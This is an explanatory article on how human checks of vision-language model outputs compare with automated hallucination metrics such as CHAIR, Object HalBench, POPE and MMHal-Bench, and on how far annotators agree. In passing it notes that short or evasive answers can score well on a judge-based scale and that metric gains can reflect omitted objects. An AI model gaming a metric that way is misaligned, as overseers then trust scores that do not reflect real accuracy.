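# Human checks of vision-language model outputs compared with automated hallucination metrics

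## What do a human check and an automated hallucination score each measure?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It can caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual parts as a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers, a language model, and a network that aligns the two. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then train the parts together on captioned images and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images.

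A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the image contradicts or does not support. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, call this a faithfulness hallucination and distinguish it from errors about the world, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. They sort faithfulness errors into object-level (apples described as peaches), attribute-level (a clock given the wrong shape) and scene-level (an object described as being to the right of another when it is to the left). Other authors classify errors differently. Chen and colleagues treat a wrong count as an object-level error, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, treat it as an attribute error, so tallies by error type from two papers are rarely comparable.

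Preference training is one way to reduce hallucinations. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked better by people, other models or fixed rules, and train the model further on these pairs. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a model on example answers. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers crowdworkers preferred. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the first model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They put the cost of 10,000 human comparisons at $3,000.

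Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let $g(y) = \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which is how far training has raised the log-probability of that answer. With $y_w$ as the better answer and $y_l$ as the worse one, the loss is

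$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

$\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss itself penalizes the model in training for drifting from the reference model.

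That loss does not measure whether an answer matches the image. The model learns whatever separates the better answers from the worse ones, which may not be accuracy. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, warn that it can learn shallow habits of wording instead. Sun and colleagues found that training with an ordinary reward model produced longer answers rather than answers with fewer hallucinations. Someone therefore has to check the outputs after training.

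In a human check, an annotator compares the output with the image and marks any false claim, whatever it is about. Wang and colleagues consider evaluation by people (or by GPT-4) relatively reliable but expensive, especially in research, where each change to an experiment requires another evaluation. Automated scores are meant to avoid that expense, and each does so by measuring something narrower.

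### Scores that count objects

The oldest of the scores in wide use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in an object-level and a sentence-level form:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

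CHAIR counts only 80 kinds of object, the ones that annotators outlined and labelled in COCO, a public collection of photographs with captions. A program splits the model's caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes "person". It then checks each object against the image's labels and against the captions people wrote for the same image.

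Rohrbach and colleagues needed both the object labels and people's captions, because using either alone made the hallucination rate too high. The labels cover dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, and their captions leave out much of what is in the picture. In one example, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. The caption names three listed objects and one is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1.

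The captions of 2018 were single sentences, but vision-language models write paragraphs, so Li and colleagues restate $\text{CHAIR}_s$ with the whole caption as the unit. A caption of any length then counts as hallucinated if it contains even one false object. When they asked LLaVA, an early open model, for a brief description instead of a short caption, its captions grew by about two fifths. Its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7% and its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ from 10.5% to 18.8%. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore needs to use the same prompt and check whether training changed the length of the answers.

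Object HalBench applies the CHAIR idea to detailed descriptions. In the version Yu and colleagues use, the images are 300 from COCO's validation set and the requests come in eight wordings. ChatGPT replaces the word-matching program: it reads the question and the model's answer, without the image, and lists the objects the answer mentions. Yu and colleagues found that it did so with better precision and recall than exact matching. Their prompt tells ChatGPT to assume that the answer is correct and to leave out colours, materials and other attributes. The two rates are

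$$\text{response-level rate} = \frac{\text{responses with a hallucinated COCO object}}{\text{responses that name a COCO object}}$$

$$\text{mention-level rate} = \frac{\text{COCO objects named falsely}}{\text{all COCO objects named}}$$

The response-level rate excludes descriptions that name no COCO object, while $\text{CHAIR}_s$ with the caption as the unit counts them as clean. Suppose a model writes 300 descriptions, of which 60 contain a false COCO object and 20 name no COCO object. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is then 60/300, or 20%, and the response-level rate is 60/280, or 21.4%.

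AMBER, the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, has a description task of its own, with 1,004 images and a list of 337 kinds of object. For each description, let $R$ be the listed objects it names, $A$ the objects annotators recorded in the image, and $H$ a set of absent objects that the annotators thought a model was likely to imagine. AMBER computes

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|}$$

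and adds Hal, which is 1 if CHAIR is above zero and 0 otherwise. It averages each value over all descriptions, whereas Object HalBench pools the mentions before dividing. Cover is there because a model can avoid false objects by naming few objects.

Which model looks better can depend on the formula. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, had a lower CHAIR than the open model Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). It also covered more of each image (67.1% against 49.4%). A model that names more objects has more chances to get at least one wrong in a description, even if each mention is more likely to be correct.

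### A grade from a judge model

MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built, has 96 questions, each with its own image: eight types of question (attributes, counting, spatial relations and so on) crossed with twelve topics. They chose questions on which one version of LLaVA hallucinated. GPT-4 serves as the judge model, the model that decides whether an output contains hallucinations. It does not receive the image. It receives the names of some object categories in the image, the question, a reference answer written by a person and the answer under test, and it returns a grade:

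| Grade | Informativeness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | no |
| 5 | very informative | no |
| 4 | somewhat informative | no |
| 3 | not informative | no |
| 2 | very informative | yes |
| 1 | somewhat informative | yes |
| 0 | not informative | yes |

Papers report the average grade, the share of answers with a hallucination (grades 0 to 2), or both. The average also depends on how informative the answers are, so it can rise while the hallucination rate stays the same. In Sun and colleagues' results, the smaller model's average rose from 1.76 to 2.05 after preference training, while its hallucination rate went from 0.67 to 0.68. The larger model's average rose from 2.43 to 2.53, and its hallucination rate went from 0.55 to 0.57. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that hallucinations had become rarer, but the judge did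 not find them in a smaller share of answers. The scale also favors cautious answers. An uninformative answer with no hallucination gets a 3, one grade above an informative answer with a single mistake, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well.

### Yes-or-no tests

In a third family of tests, the model answers direct questions instead of describing the image. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from Li and colleagues, uses six questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" for each of 500 COCO images. Three are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, by how frequent they are in the whole dataset, or by how often they appear together with what is in the picture. The last method, called adversarial, is the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best of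 the five models Li and colleagues tested, scored 89.3 with random objects and 78.5 with adversarial ones. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses the same three subsets.

Those scores are F1 values. With "yes" as the answer of interest, precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of present objects to which it answers "yes", and

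$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On POPE, a model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. One of the five models did this, so a POPE F1 in the high sixties can come from a model that doesn't distinguish at all between objects that are in the image and objects that aren't.

The yes-or-no (discriminative) part of AMBER has 4,924 prompts on whether an object is present, 7,628 on an object's state, number or action, and 1,664 on whether two objects touch. It reverses POPE's calculation by measuring precision and recall for the answer "no", because the hallucination is a "yes" to a question whose true answer is "no". This makes a large difference for models that tend to answer "yes". mPLUG-Owl, which answered "yes" to 96% of POPE's questions with random objects, has an F1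 of 68.1 there and 18.9 on AMBER. AMBER also reports a combined score, the average of this F1 and 1 minus its CHAIR score.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's yes-or-no answers predict what it writes freely. Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445. But InstructBLIP's captions in their CHAIR tests averaged fewer than nine words, which leaves little room for a contradiction. Sun and colleagues report that yes-or-no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions, and Yu and colleagues left such tests out of their hallucination benchmarks for a similar reason. For long outputs, the researchers who doubt the link seem to have the better case.

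### One description, scored both ways

Take an invented photograph of a kitchen. A cat sits on a chair to the left of a dining table. On the table are two cups and a bowl, and behind it is a window with an empty sill. A model writes:

> A cat sits on a chair to the right of a dining table. Three cups stand beside a bowl. A vase stands in the middle. A candle burns on the windowsill.

Every sentence contains one error. "Vase" is among COCO's 80 objects and "candle" is not.

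| Sentence | In the image | CHAIR | Human span marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, chair, dining table | Chair is on the left | 3 objects, all present | "to the right of": position |
| Cups, bowl | Two cups | 2 objects, both present | "Three": number |
| Vase | No vase | 1 object, hallucinated | "A vase": object |
| Candle | No candle | Not counted | "A candle": object |
| Whole description | Four errors | 1 of 6 objects, or 16.7%; description counts as hallucinated | 4 spans; description counts as hallucinated |

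A span is a stretch of words that an annotator marks as hallucinated. The labels in the last column follow the pattern of MHumanEval, a set of 146 prompts for which Yu and colleagues had people mark spans and name the type of each error.

Both methods classify the whole description as hallucinated, since each finds at least one hallucination. Their results can diverge when training changes the description. Suppose training removes only the sentence about the vase. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ falls from 16.7% to zero, and CHAIR now classifies the description as free of hallucinations, but it still contains the three others the annotator marked. Now suppose training instead corrects the position and the count and removes the candle, but leaves the vase. The annotator's count falls from four to one, while CHAIR stays the same.

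The other tests would not settle the matter. On MMHal-Bench's scale, the description could score at most 2, even with three of its errors repaired. A longer list of objects might include candles, but it would not check the number of cups. An AMBER question could cover whether there are three cups in the image, but the reply would be a new output, and the model might well answer correctly after writing the wrong number in its description.

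### Three meanings of agreement

A paper's claim that a score agrees with human judgments can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Agreement between a human check and an automated score can mean that both give the same verdict on one output. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 and human judges agreed in 94% of cases on whether an MMHal-Bench answer contained a hallucination. The answers came from two models with hallucination rates, by GPT-4's grades, of 0.84 and 0.61. A judge that labeled every answer a hallucination would therefore have agreed with people in very roughly 70% of cases, so the 94% should be compared with that figure rather than with zero or 50%. Sensitivity (the share of faulty outputs that the metric flags) and specificity (the share of sound outputs that it passes) are together more informative here than a single agreement rate.

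An automated score can also agree with human evaluation by ranking models in the same order. The usual measure of this is criterion validity, the correlation between the two across models. A score can get many single outputs wrong and still rank models well if its mistakes fall evenly across them, but often they don't. Yu and colleagues compared nine models, including LRV, which limits hallucination by keeping its responses short. LRV had the fourth-lowest response-level rate on Object HalBench, 32.3%, but the highest rate on MHumanEval, 82.9%, when people marked errors of every type.

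For preference training, the most important kind of agreement between a human check and an automated score is whether they show the same size of improvement. Both rank RLHF-V, the model Yu and colleagues trained, above Muffin, the model they started from, but they differ on how much it improved. On Object HalBench, the automated benchmark, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, a relative reduction of 75.8%. On MHumanEval, the share of answers in which people marked a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative reduction of 34.8%. The share with errors of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 25.7%. Even for objects alone, the automated reduction is more than twice the human one. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because MHumanEval includes many short questions and Object HalBench has only detailed descriptions.

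An automated score can also show progress where there is none. Suppose people find hallucinations in 60 of 100 outputs both before and after training. The score flags 54 of those 60 outputs before training but only 36 afterwards, because more of the remaining errors are of kinds it does not count. Even with no false alarms, the reported rate drops from 54% to 36%, a relative reduction of one third.

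## How do people mark hallucinated spans, and how far do they agree with one another?

Although the comparisons so far have treated the human count as correct, people also miss errors and disagree about what counts as one. Part of any gap between a human check and an automated score may therefore come from the human check.

For MHumanEval, Yu and colleagues took 50 prompts from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench to cover both long descriptions and short questions. Annotators mark the hallucinated segments of each answer and label each segment as object, position, number or other. The rate for a type is the share of the 146 answers with at least one segment of that type, so an answer with a false object and a wrong count counts toward both rates. The "other" category is broad. When annotators corrected answers for the training data, Yu and colleagues used a finer list, in which attributes,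 actions and miscellaneous errors together made up 22.1% of the corrected segments.

In describing the protocol, Yu and colleagues do not say how many people labelled each answer or whether those people knew which model had written it. They also do not report how far annotators agreed or how any differences were settled. Readers therefore can't tell whether a rate reflects one person's judgment or a consensus.

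*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, used the same 146 prompts but labelled only whole responses, to control the cost. These labels give the overall hallucination rate but not the types or number of errors. If training reduces an answer's errors from five to one, the answer still counts as hallucinated.

### Marking one answer

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, document their procedure much more fully. They built SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images, divided equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five open vision-language models wrote 18,400 of the answers. The other 1,600 contain deliberate mistakes. Writers produced 400 of these, and the team machine-translated them into the other three languages and checked the translations. Many of the questions invite errors, for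 example by resting on a false premise or asking about an odd image, such as one of a three-legged cat.

Mickus and colleagues recruited twelve annotators per language, most of them European university students, and lost one French annotator. After practice items and a briefing, each annotator marked about 1,250 answers in a month for roughly €15 an hour. Three annotators marked each answer independently.

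Annotation schemes divide text into different units. SHEEP records marks character by character, while MHumanEval uses segments. To produce training data for RLAIF-V, a language model split each response into single claims (for instance, that a clock reads around 11:20) and left out opinions. The unit affects the count because a long span has more weight than a short one when researchers count characters, but not when they count claims.

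The annotator then decides which claims the image does not support. Omissions don't count, since SHEEP measures whether an answer is correct, not whether it is complete. A factual claim that nobody could verify from the image does count, even if it is true.

Annotators mark the fewest characters that must be changed or deleted to make the answer correct, and they prefer content words to function words. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) gives the example of an image that shows exactly three apples and the answer "There are five apples and a banana". The spans are "five" and "a banana".

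Each span then gets one of five labels:

| Label | When annotators use it |
|---|---|
| Invention | The object, person, property or event is not in the image |
| Mischaracterization | It is in the image, but the answer gets its type, color, activity or position wrong |
| Misread text | The answer misreports writing that is legible in the image |
| Miscounting | The answer gives a wrong quantity of visible things |
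| Other | Nothing else fits; the annotator adds a comment |

In the kitchen description from the previous section, the cat's position would be a mischaracterization, the three cups would be a miscount, and the vase and candle would be inventions.

The last step in SHEEP merges the annotations by keeping all three sets of spans and giving each character the share of annotators who marked it (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). One French item shows how much the sets can differ. Asked what the black sheep is doing, a model answered in 168 characters that it was grazing, that its head was bent down and that it was busy grazing on the green lawn around it. All three annotators labelled the spans they marked as inventions.

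| Annotator | Marked text, in translation | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | "black sheep", "grazing the grass", "We can see its head bent down", "it is busy grazing" | 90 |
| B | From "black sheep" to "the grass", and from "head" to "busy grazing" | 111 |
| C | The whole answer | 168 |

All three annotators marked only 74 of the same characters. Annotator C seems to have ignored the instruction to avoid marking full sentences, though the minimal correction is hard to identify when the sheep itself is hallucinated.

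### How far three people agree

The usual measure for spans is overlap, or intersection over union. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of characters that two annotators marked,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one annotator marks "five" and "a banana" in the apple sentence and another marks "five apples" and "banana". They found the same two errors, but only 10 of the 19 characters marked by either annotator were marked by both, so their overlap is 10/19, or 0.53. For the sheep, the three pairs have overlaps of 0.58, 0.54 and 0.66, averaging 0.59. Annotators can therefore agree completely that an answer is wrong, and on the type of error, even when their overlap is low.

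Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on whether an answer contains any hallucination separately, with a form of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that coin tosses would produce. With two possible verdicts it reduces to

$$\alpha = 1 - 2D$$

where $D$ is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. This makes the published values easy to translate. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of answers on which the three split is $1.5D$.

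| Answers | $\alpha$, any hallucination | Pairs that agree | Answers with a split verdict | $\alpha$, type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs chosen at random | 0.41 | 70.5% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Model outputs preselected by a judge model | 0.46 | 73% | 41% | 0.50 |
| Written by people | 0.57 | 78.5% | 32% | 0.63 |

The last column compares the labels given to each annotator's first span, and covers only answers in which all the annotators found a hallucination. Annotators often confused invention with mischaracterization.

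On the random outputs, counting an answer as hallucinated when any of the three annotators marks something would give a rate 44 percentage points higher than requiring all three to mark something. A response-level rate from several annotators is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the rule for combining their judgments.

The human-written answers allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes a single annotator misses. Each answer contains a planted mistake that the writer was supposed to make visible from the image, so every annotator should have marked something. If annotators miss these mistakes independently and equally often, a disagreement of 21.5% implies that each misses about 12% of them, which is a sensitivity of about 88%. The true miss rate is higher if some mistakes were hard for everybody, because annotators who miss the same mistake are counted as agreeing.

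Agreement on spans is lower. For the preselected outputs, the average overlap between two annotators was 0.42, or 0.31 if the labels also had to match. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, analysed the same data by character and found that 80 to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators. That count gives most weight to long spans, so it exaggerates disagreement about the errors themselves.

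### Programs against the merged labels

SHEEP was also used in SHROOM-Visions 2026, a contest in which programs had to find and label hallucinated spans. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 623 submissions from 27 teams. Teams had about 15,200 annotated answers for training. The test set had 4,800 answers with hidden labels, including all the answers written by people.

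Vázquez and colleagues scored each program in three ways. One score measures how well the program's marks overlap with all the characters that at least one annotator marked, which favors programs that mark a lot of text. In the sheep example, those characters make up the whole answer, so a program that marked exactly the same text as annotator A would score 90/168, or 0.54, and one that marked only the characters that every annotator marked would score 0.44.

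The second score is a Spearman correlation. The program gives each character a probability of belonging to a hallucination. The score is high if these probabilities rank the characters in the same order as the share of annotators who marked them, which rewards less certain predictions where annotators disagreed. The third score computes the same correlation separately for each type of error and averages the results, so a program loses credit for a wrong label.

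The best averages across the four languages were 0.51 for overlap, 0.58 for correlation and 0.46 for correlation with labels. The table lists the top-ranked program in each language next to the overlap between human annotators.

| Language | Overlap between two people | Program: overlap | Program: correlation | Program: correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
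| French | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Italian | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

These figures don't show that the programs outperform people, because the human figures compare one person with another on model outputs only, while the programs' figures compare a program with the combined marks of three people. The programs' test set also includes answers written by people, on which annotators agreed more.

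A program also gets a full score for marking nothing in an answer where no annotator marked anything, so a baseline that never marks anything scored 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese. The actual entries left 31 to 46% of answers unmarked, while the annotators left 15.5 to 25.5% unmarked. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture this difference well.

The ranking of the programs is also uncertain. When the organisers resampled the test set, the English winner placed anywhere from first to tenth. The ranking also depended on which answers were used. For Chinese, the rankings on random outputs and on answers written by people had a correlation of only 0.575 when labels counted towards the score.

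Ehsan and colleagues, whose entry came first in French, Italian and Chinese, combined the votes of five vision-language models. On average, 0.11 annotators marked each character that none of the models flagged, and 2.07 marked each character that all five flagged. The models' votes were therefore more divided where the annotators were more divided, which suggests that much of the human disagreement comes from ambiguous text rather than carelessness. However, four of the five models had trained on these annotators' labels and could have learned to reproduce their habits, which weakens this evidence.

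### Cases that divide annotators

Much of the difficulty in marking hallucinated spans comes from plausible inferences. Under the SHEEP guidelines, an annotator marks "This is a beach in Thailand" if the beach could be anywhere, but accepts "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The word "teacher" is an error unless the image supports it, for example by showing the man standing in front of a classroom of students. In less clear cases, annotators have to decide how much evidence is enough, and their decisions depend on what they know. Ehsan and colleagues found that annotators had marked some correctly identified places as hallucinations because nothing in the image named them. They also found that annotators had marked accurate descriptions that accompanied a wrong attribute.

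Annotators may also disagree about cautious wording. Mickus and colleagues write that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", since caution is desirable in a model. But the guidelines exempt only the phrase itself and still require annotators to evaluate the claim that follows. If an answer says that a generic beach "might be in Thailand", one annotator could reasonably mark "Thailand" and another could leave the sentence unmarked.

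The boundary for vague counts is also unclear. Under the instructions for SHEEP's judge model, "many people" is a miscount if the image shows two. The guidelines for human annotators list only exact numbers and numbers given for things nobody could count, and neither set of instructions makes clear whether six people are "many".

Judging a claim about mood depends on how the annotator reads a face or a scene. The guidelines accept the statement that a man is sad because he lost his job if his expression and posture suggest sadness and the image also shows, for example, a termination notice and packed belongings. Without the notice, an annotator might accept that he is sad but mark the reason as an error. This matters for MHumanEval because one of Object HalBench's eight request wordings asks for the "overall mood or atmosphere". Yu and colleagues give no rule for such claims in their protocol,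 although in their printed examples they color "unreasonable extensions" differently from hallucinations.

CHAIR and Object HalBench count none of these cases, unless an inference adds an object on their lists. When annotators mark a mood or a place name as hallucinated, the human rate rises and the automated rate stays the same. The automated metric has missed an error only if the annotators who marked the span are right.

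### How much of the gap could be disagreement

Disagreement over where spans begin and end cannot explain the gap on MHumanEval, because MHumanEval's rates depend only on whether an answer has a marked segment of a given type. Missed errors don't explain it either, as long as annotators miss the same proportion before and after the model's training. If they catch 80% of the faulty answers both times and never mark a correct one, both measured rates are a fifth below the true rates, and the relative reduction stays the same.

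False marks do matter. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the human rates before and after training, and let $f$ be the share of sound answers in which an annotator marks an error anyway. If annotators are equally reliable both times,

$$\text{true relative reduction} = \frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_0 - f}$$

In the human evaluation of RLHF-V, the rate of false objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a reduction of 34.8%, compared with 75.8% on Object HalBench. Annotators may have marked false objects in some answers that had none. If they did so in a share $f$ of those answers, the true reduction would be 41% with $f$ at 5% and 50% with $f$ at 10%. It would match the Object HalBench result only with $f$ at about 18%.

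An error rate of 18% is high but possible. Two people who independently made mistakes at that rate would disagree on about 30% of sound answers, roughly as often as pairs disagreed on SHEEP's random outputs. But SHEEP's annotators were looking for every type of error, in answers to questions chosen to provoke errors. People should disagree less about whether an ordinary photograph contains a chair. A rate of 5 to 10% seems more plausible for objects and would account for 6 to 15 points of the 41-point gap. The 5 to 10% range is a guess, since Yu and colleagues report no agreement figures that would narrow it.

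The small sample also adds uncertainty. The two human rates correspond to 49 and 32 answers out of 146, so a different verdict on five of the later answers would change the relative reduction from 35% to either 45% or 24%. There is no information about whether annotators were blinded, but a lack of blinding is less likely to explain why the human improvement is smaller than the automated one. Annotators who knew which model had been trained would probably be more lenient with it, which would make the human improvement look larger.

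## What did people find in models trained on human feedback?

RLHF-V is unusually informative because Yu and colleagues published human-checked rates for each type of error in Muffin (the model they started from), the finished model and several versions in between.

Their annotators corrected about 1,400 of Muffin's answers instead of choosing between two answers. They rewrote the segments that the image did not support, on average 2.65 segments in an answer of 64 words. The original then served as the worse answer and the corrected version as the better one. Since the two share most of their wording, the model has less opportunity to learn differences in style rather than accuracy.

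Yu and colleagues also changed the DPO loss so that corrected text has more influence. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer (the words and word pieces a model processes). Their version uses

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in u} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p_i\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|$$

where $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ the set of corrected ones, $p_i$ the probability of token $i$ given everything before it, and $\gamma = 5$. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, the corrections have 29% of the weight instead of 8%.

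Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a public collection of short questions about images with answers from people, and stopped cropping training images, since a crop can cut out an object that the text mentions. The usual before-and-after comparison therefore reflects these changes as well as preference training.

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 50.5% | 12.2% | 75.8% |
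| Object HalBench, mention-level rate | 24.5% | 7.5% | 69.4% |
| MHumanEval, false object | 33.6% | 21.9% | 34.8% |
| MHumanEval, wrong position | 16.4% | 7.5% | 54.3% |
| MHumanEval, wrong number | 26.0% | 14.4% | 44.6% |
| MHumanEval, any error | 74.7% | 55.5% | 25.7% |

The abstract of *RLHF-V* reports a 34.8% reduction in "the hallucination rate", but this figure covers only false objects.

Each named type of error fell by more than a third, but the overall rate of faulty answers fell by only a quarter. This is partly because an answer with a false object and a wrong count is still faulty if training fixes only one of them. Another reason is the broad "other" category. After training, people found a false object in 32 of the 146 answers, a wrong position in 11 and a wrong number in 21. Even if no answer had two of these errors, they would account for only 64 of the 81 faulty answers,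 so at least 17, about a fifth, had only "other" errors.

The weighted loss made little difference by comparison. People found 81 faulty answers with the weighted loss and 84 with ordinary DPO on the same data, and the number of answers with a false object was the same. A sample of 146 is too small to distinguish two methods with such similar results.

### The 50 long descriptions

Since Object HalBench has only detailed descriptions, a fairer comparison would use only MHumanEval's 50 long descriptions. Yu and colleagues don't report results for those separately, but the results can be calculated under one assumption.

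Because they did not trust GPT-4 to find hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, they had people label its 96 answers, and they report the rates: 68.8% for Muffin and 52.1% for RLHF-V. Assume that these labels are the same ones that went into MHumanEval, which contains all 96 questions. Then:

| Faulty answers | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| All 146 | 109 | 81 |
| The 96 from MMHal-Bench | 66 | 50 |
| The remaining 50 long descriptions | 43 (86%) | 31 (62%) |

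Yu and colleagues do not confirm the assumption, but their other results fit it. The same subtraction gives between 31 and 50 faulty descriptions for each of the 13 models and variants they tested. Two have exactly 50 and none has more, although some could easily have exceeded 50 if the labels came from separate exercises.

On long descriptions, the human rate fell by 24 percentage points, compared with 19 points on the whole of MHumanEval and 38 points on Object HalBench. Matching the prompts therefore closes about a quarter of the percentage-point gap with Object HalBench, but the relative reduction in the human rate changes little, from 25.7% to 27.9%. The sample of 50 descriptions also leaves considerable sampling error. If the two sets of outputs were independent samples, the 95% margin on the 24 points would be about 16 points either way.

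This still compares people who marked every kind of error with a program that counts objects. The split of false objects between long and short prompts is unknown, but it is possible to calculate the split that would make the two methods agree. If Object HalBench's rates held for the 50 long descriptions, about 25 of them would have contained a false object before training and 6 afterwards. People found false objects in 49 of all 146 answers before training and 32 after, which would leave 24 of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers with a false object before and 26 after. So the prompts could explain the whole gap for objects only if training did not reduce false objects in the MMHal-Bench answers, even though the number of faulty answers there fell from 66 to 50. That seems unlikely, though it is possible because the improvement could have been in counts and positions.

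### An automated gain before any preference training

A later paper, *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025), makes it possible to split the improvement into two steps. It introduced a variant of DPO that also trains on pairs of images, one intact and one degraded with noise. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues applied this method to the version of Muffin that Yu and colleagues had already fine-tuned on VQAv2, using human corrections from Yu's group. They tested that version on Object HalBench before training it further, and Yu and colleagues had published human labels for what appears to be the same intermediate model.

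| Measure | Muffin | After VQAv2 tuning | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 50.5% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Human: false object | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Human: wrong position | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Human: wrong number | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| Human: any error | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| Faulty long descriptions (derived) | 43 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 cut the automated hallucination rate by 57%, but people found false objects in one more answer than before. Preference training then cut the automated rate by 43% and the rate at which people found false objects by 36%. For objects, the two measures therefore show roughly similar reductions from preference training alone. Most of the difference between them in the headline comparison comes from the earlier VQAv2 fine-tuning.

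The mix of prompts explains this first step even less well than it explains the whole recipe. By the same calculation as before, Object HalBench's rates would mean that about 14 of the 50 long descriptions lost their false objects. For the human total to stay flat, about 15 more MMHal-Bench answers would need to contain a false object, yet the number of faulty answers in that group fell by ten.

It is less clear why the automated rate fell so far. VQAv2's answers are very short, so the tuned model may have written shorter descriptions that name fewer of COCO's 80 objects. It might also have replaced listed objects with unlisted ones, which people would still mark. Neither paper reports the description lengths that would settle this.

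The comparison also combines measurements from two papers, and the rates could shift if the papers used different versions of ChatGPT to extract the objects. The shift is probably not large. When Fu and colleagues trained the intermediate model with DPO, they got 13.1% in their main results and 10.7% in a more detailed breakdown. The 12.2% that Yu and colleagues report for RLHF-V falls between these two figures.

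Fu and colleagues also measured how many of the objects in each image the descriptions mention. This recall was 56.3% for the intermediate model, 51.8% after DPO and 41.0% after CHiP, whose response-level rate was 6.2%. At least some of the later improvement on Object HalBench therefore coincided with descriptions leaving out more objects. Fu and colleagues used a different base model, LLaVA-1.6, to check whether CHiP simply shortens descriptions, and found that average length fell only from 164 to 151. When they read the answers, they found that the model trained with CHiP tends to skip objects that are ambiguous in the image. Skipping these objects may well be desirable, but it is not the same as identifying them correctly.

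### Why people preferred GPT-4V

On Object HalBench, RLHF-V has a slightly lower response-level hallucination rate than GPT-4V, 12.2% against 13.6%. But people found errors in more of RLHF-V's answers, 55.5% against 45.9% for GPT-4V. The human labels don't support the conclusion that the automated score was wrong about objects.

| Measure | RLHF-V | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, mention-level rate | 7.5% | 7.3% |
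| Human: false object | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Human: wrong position | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Human: wrong number | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Faulty long descriptions (derived) | 31 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
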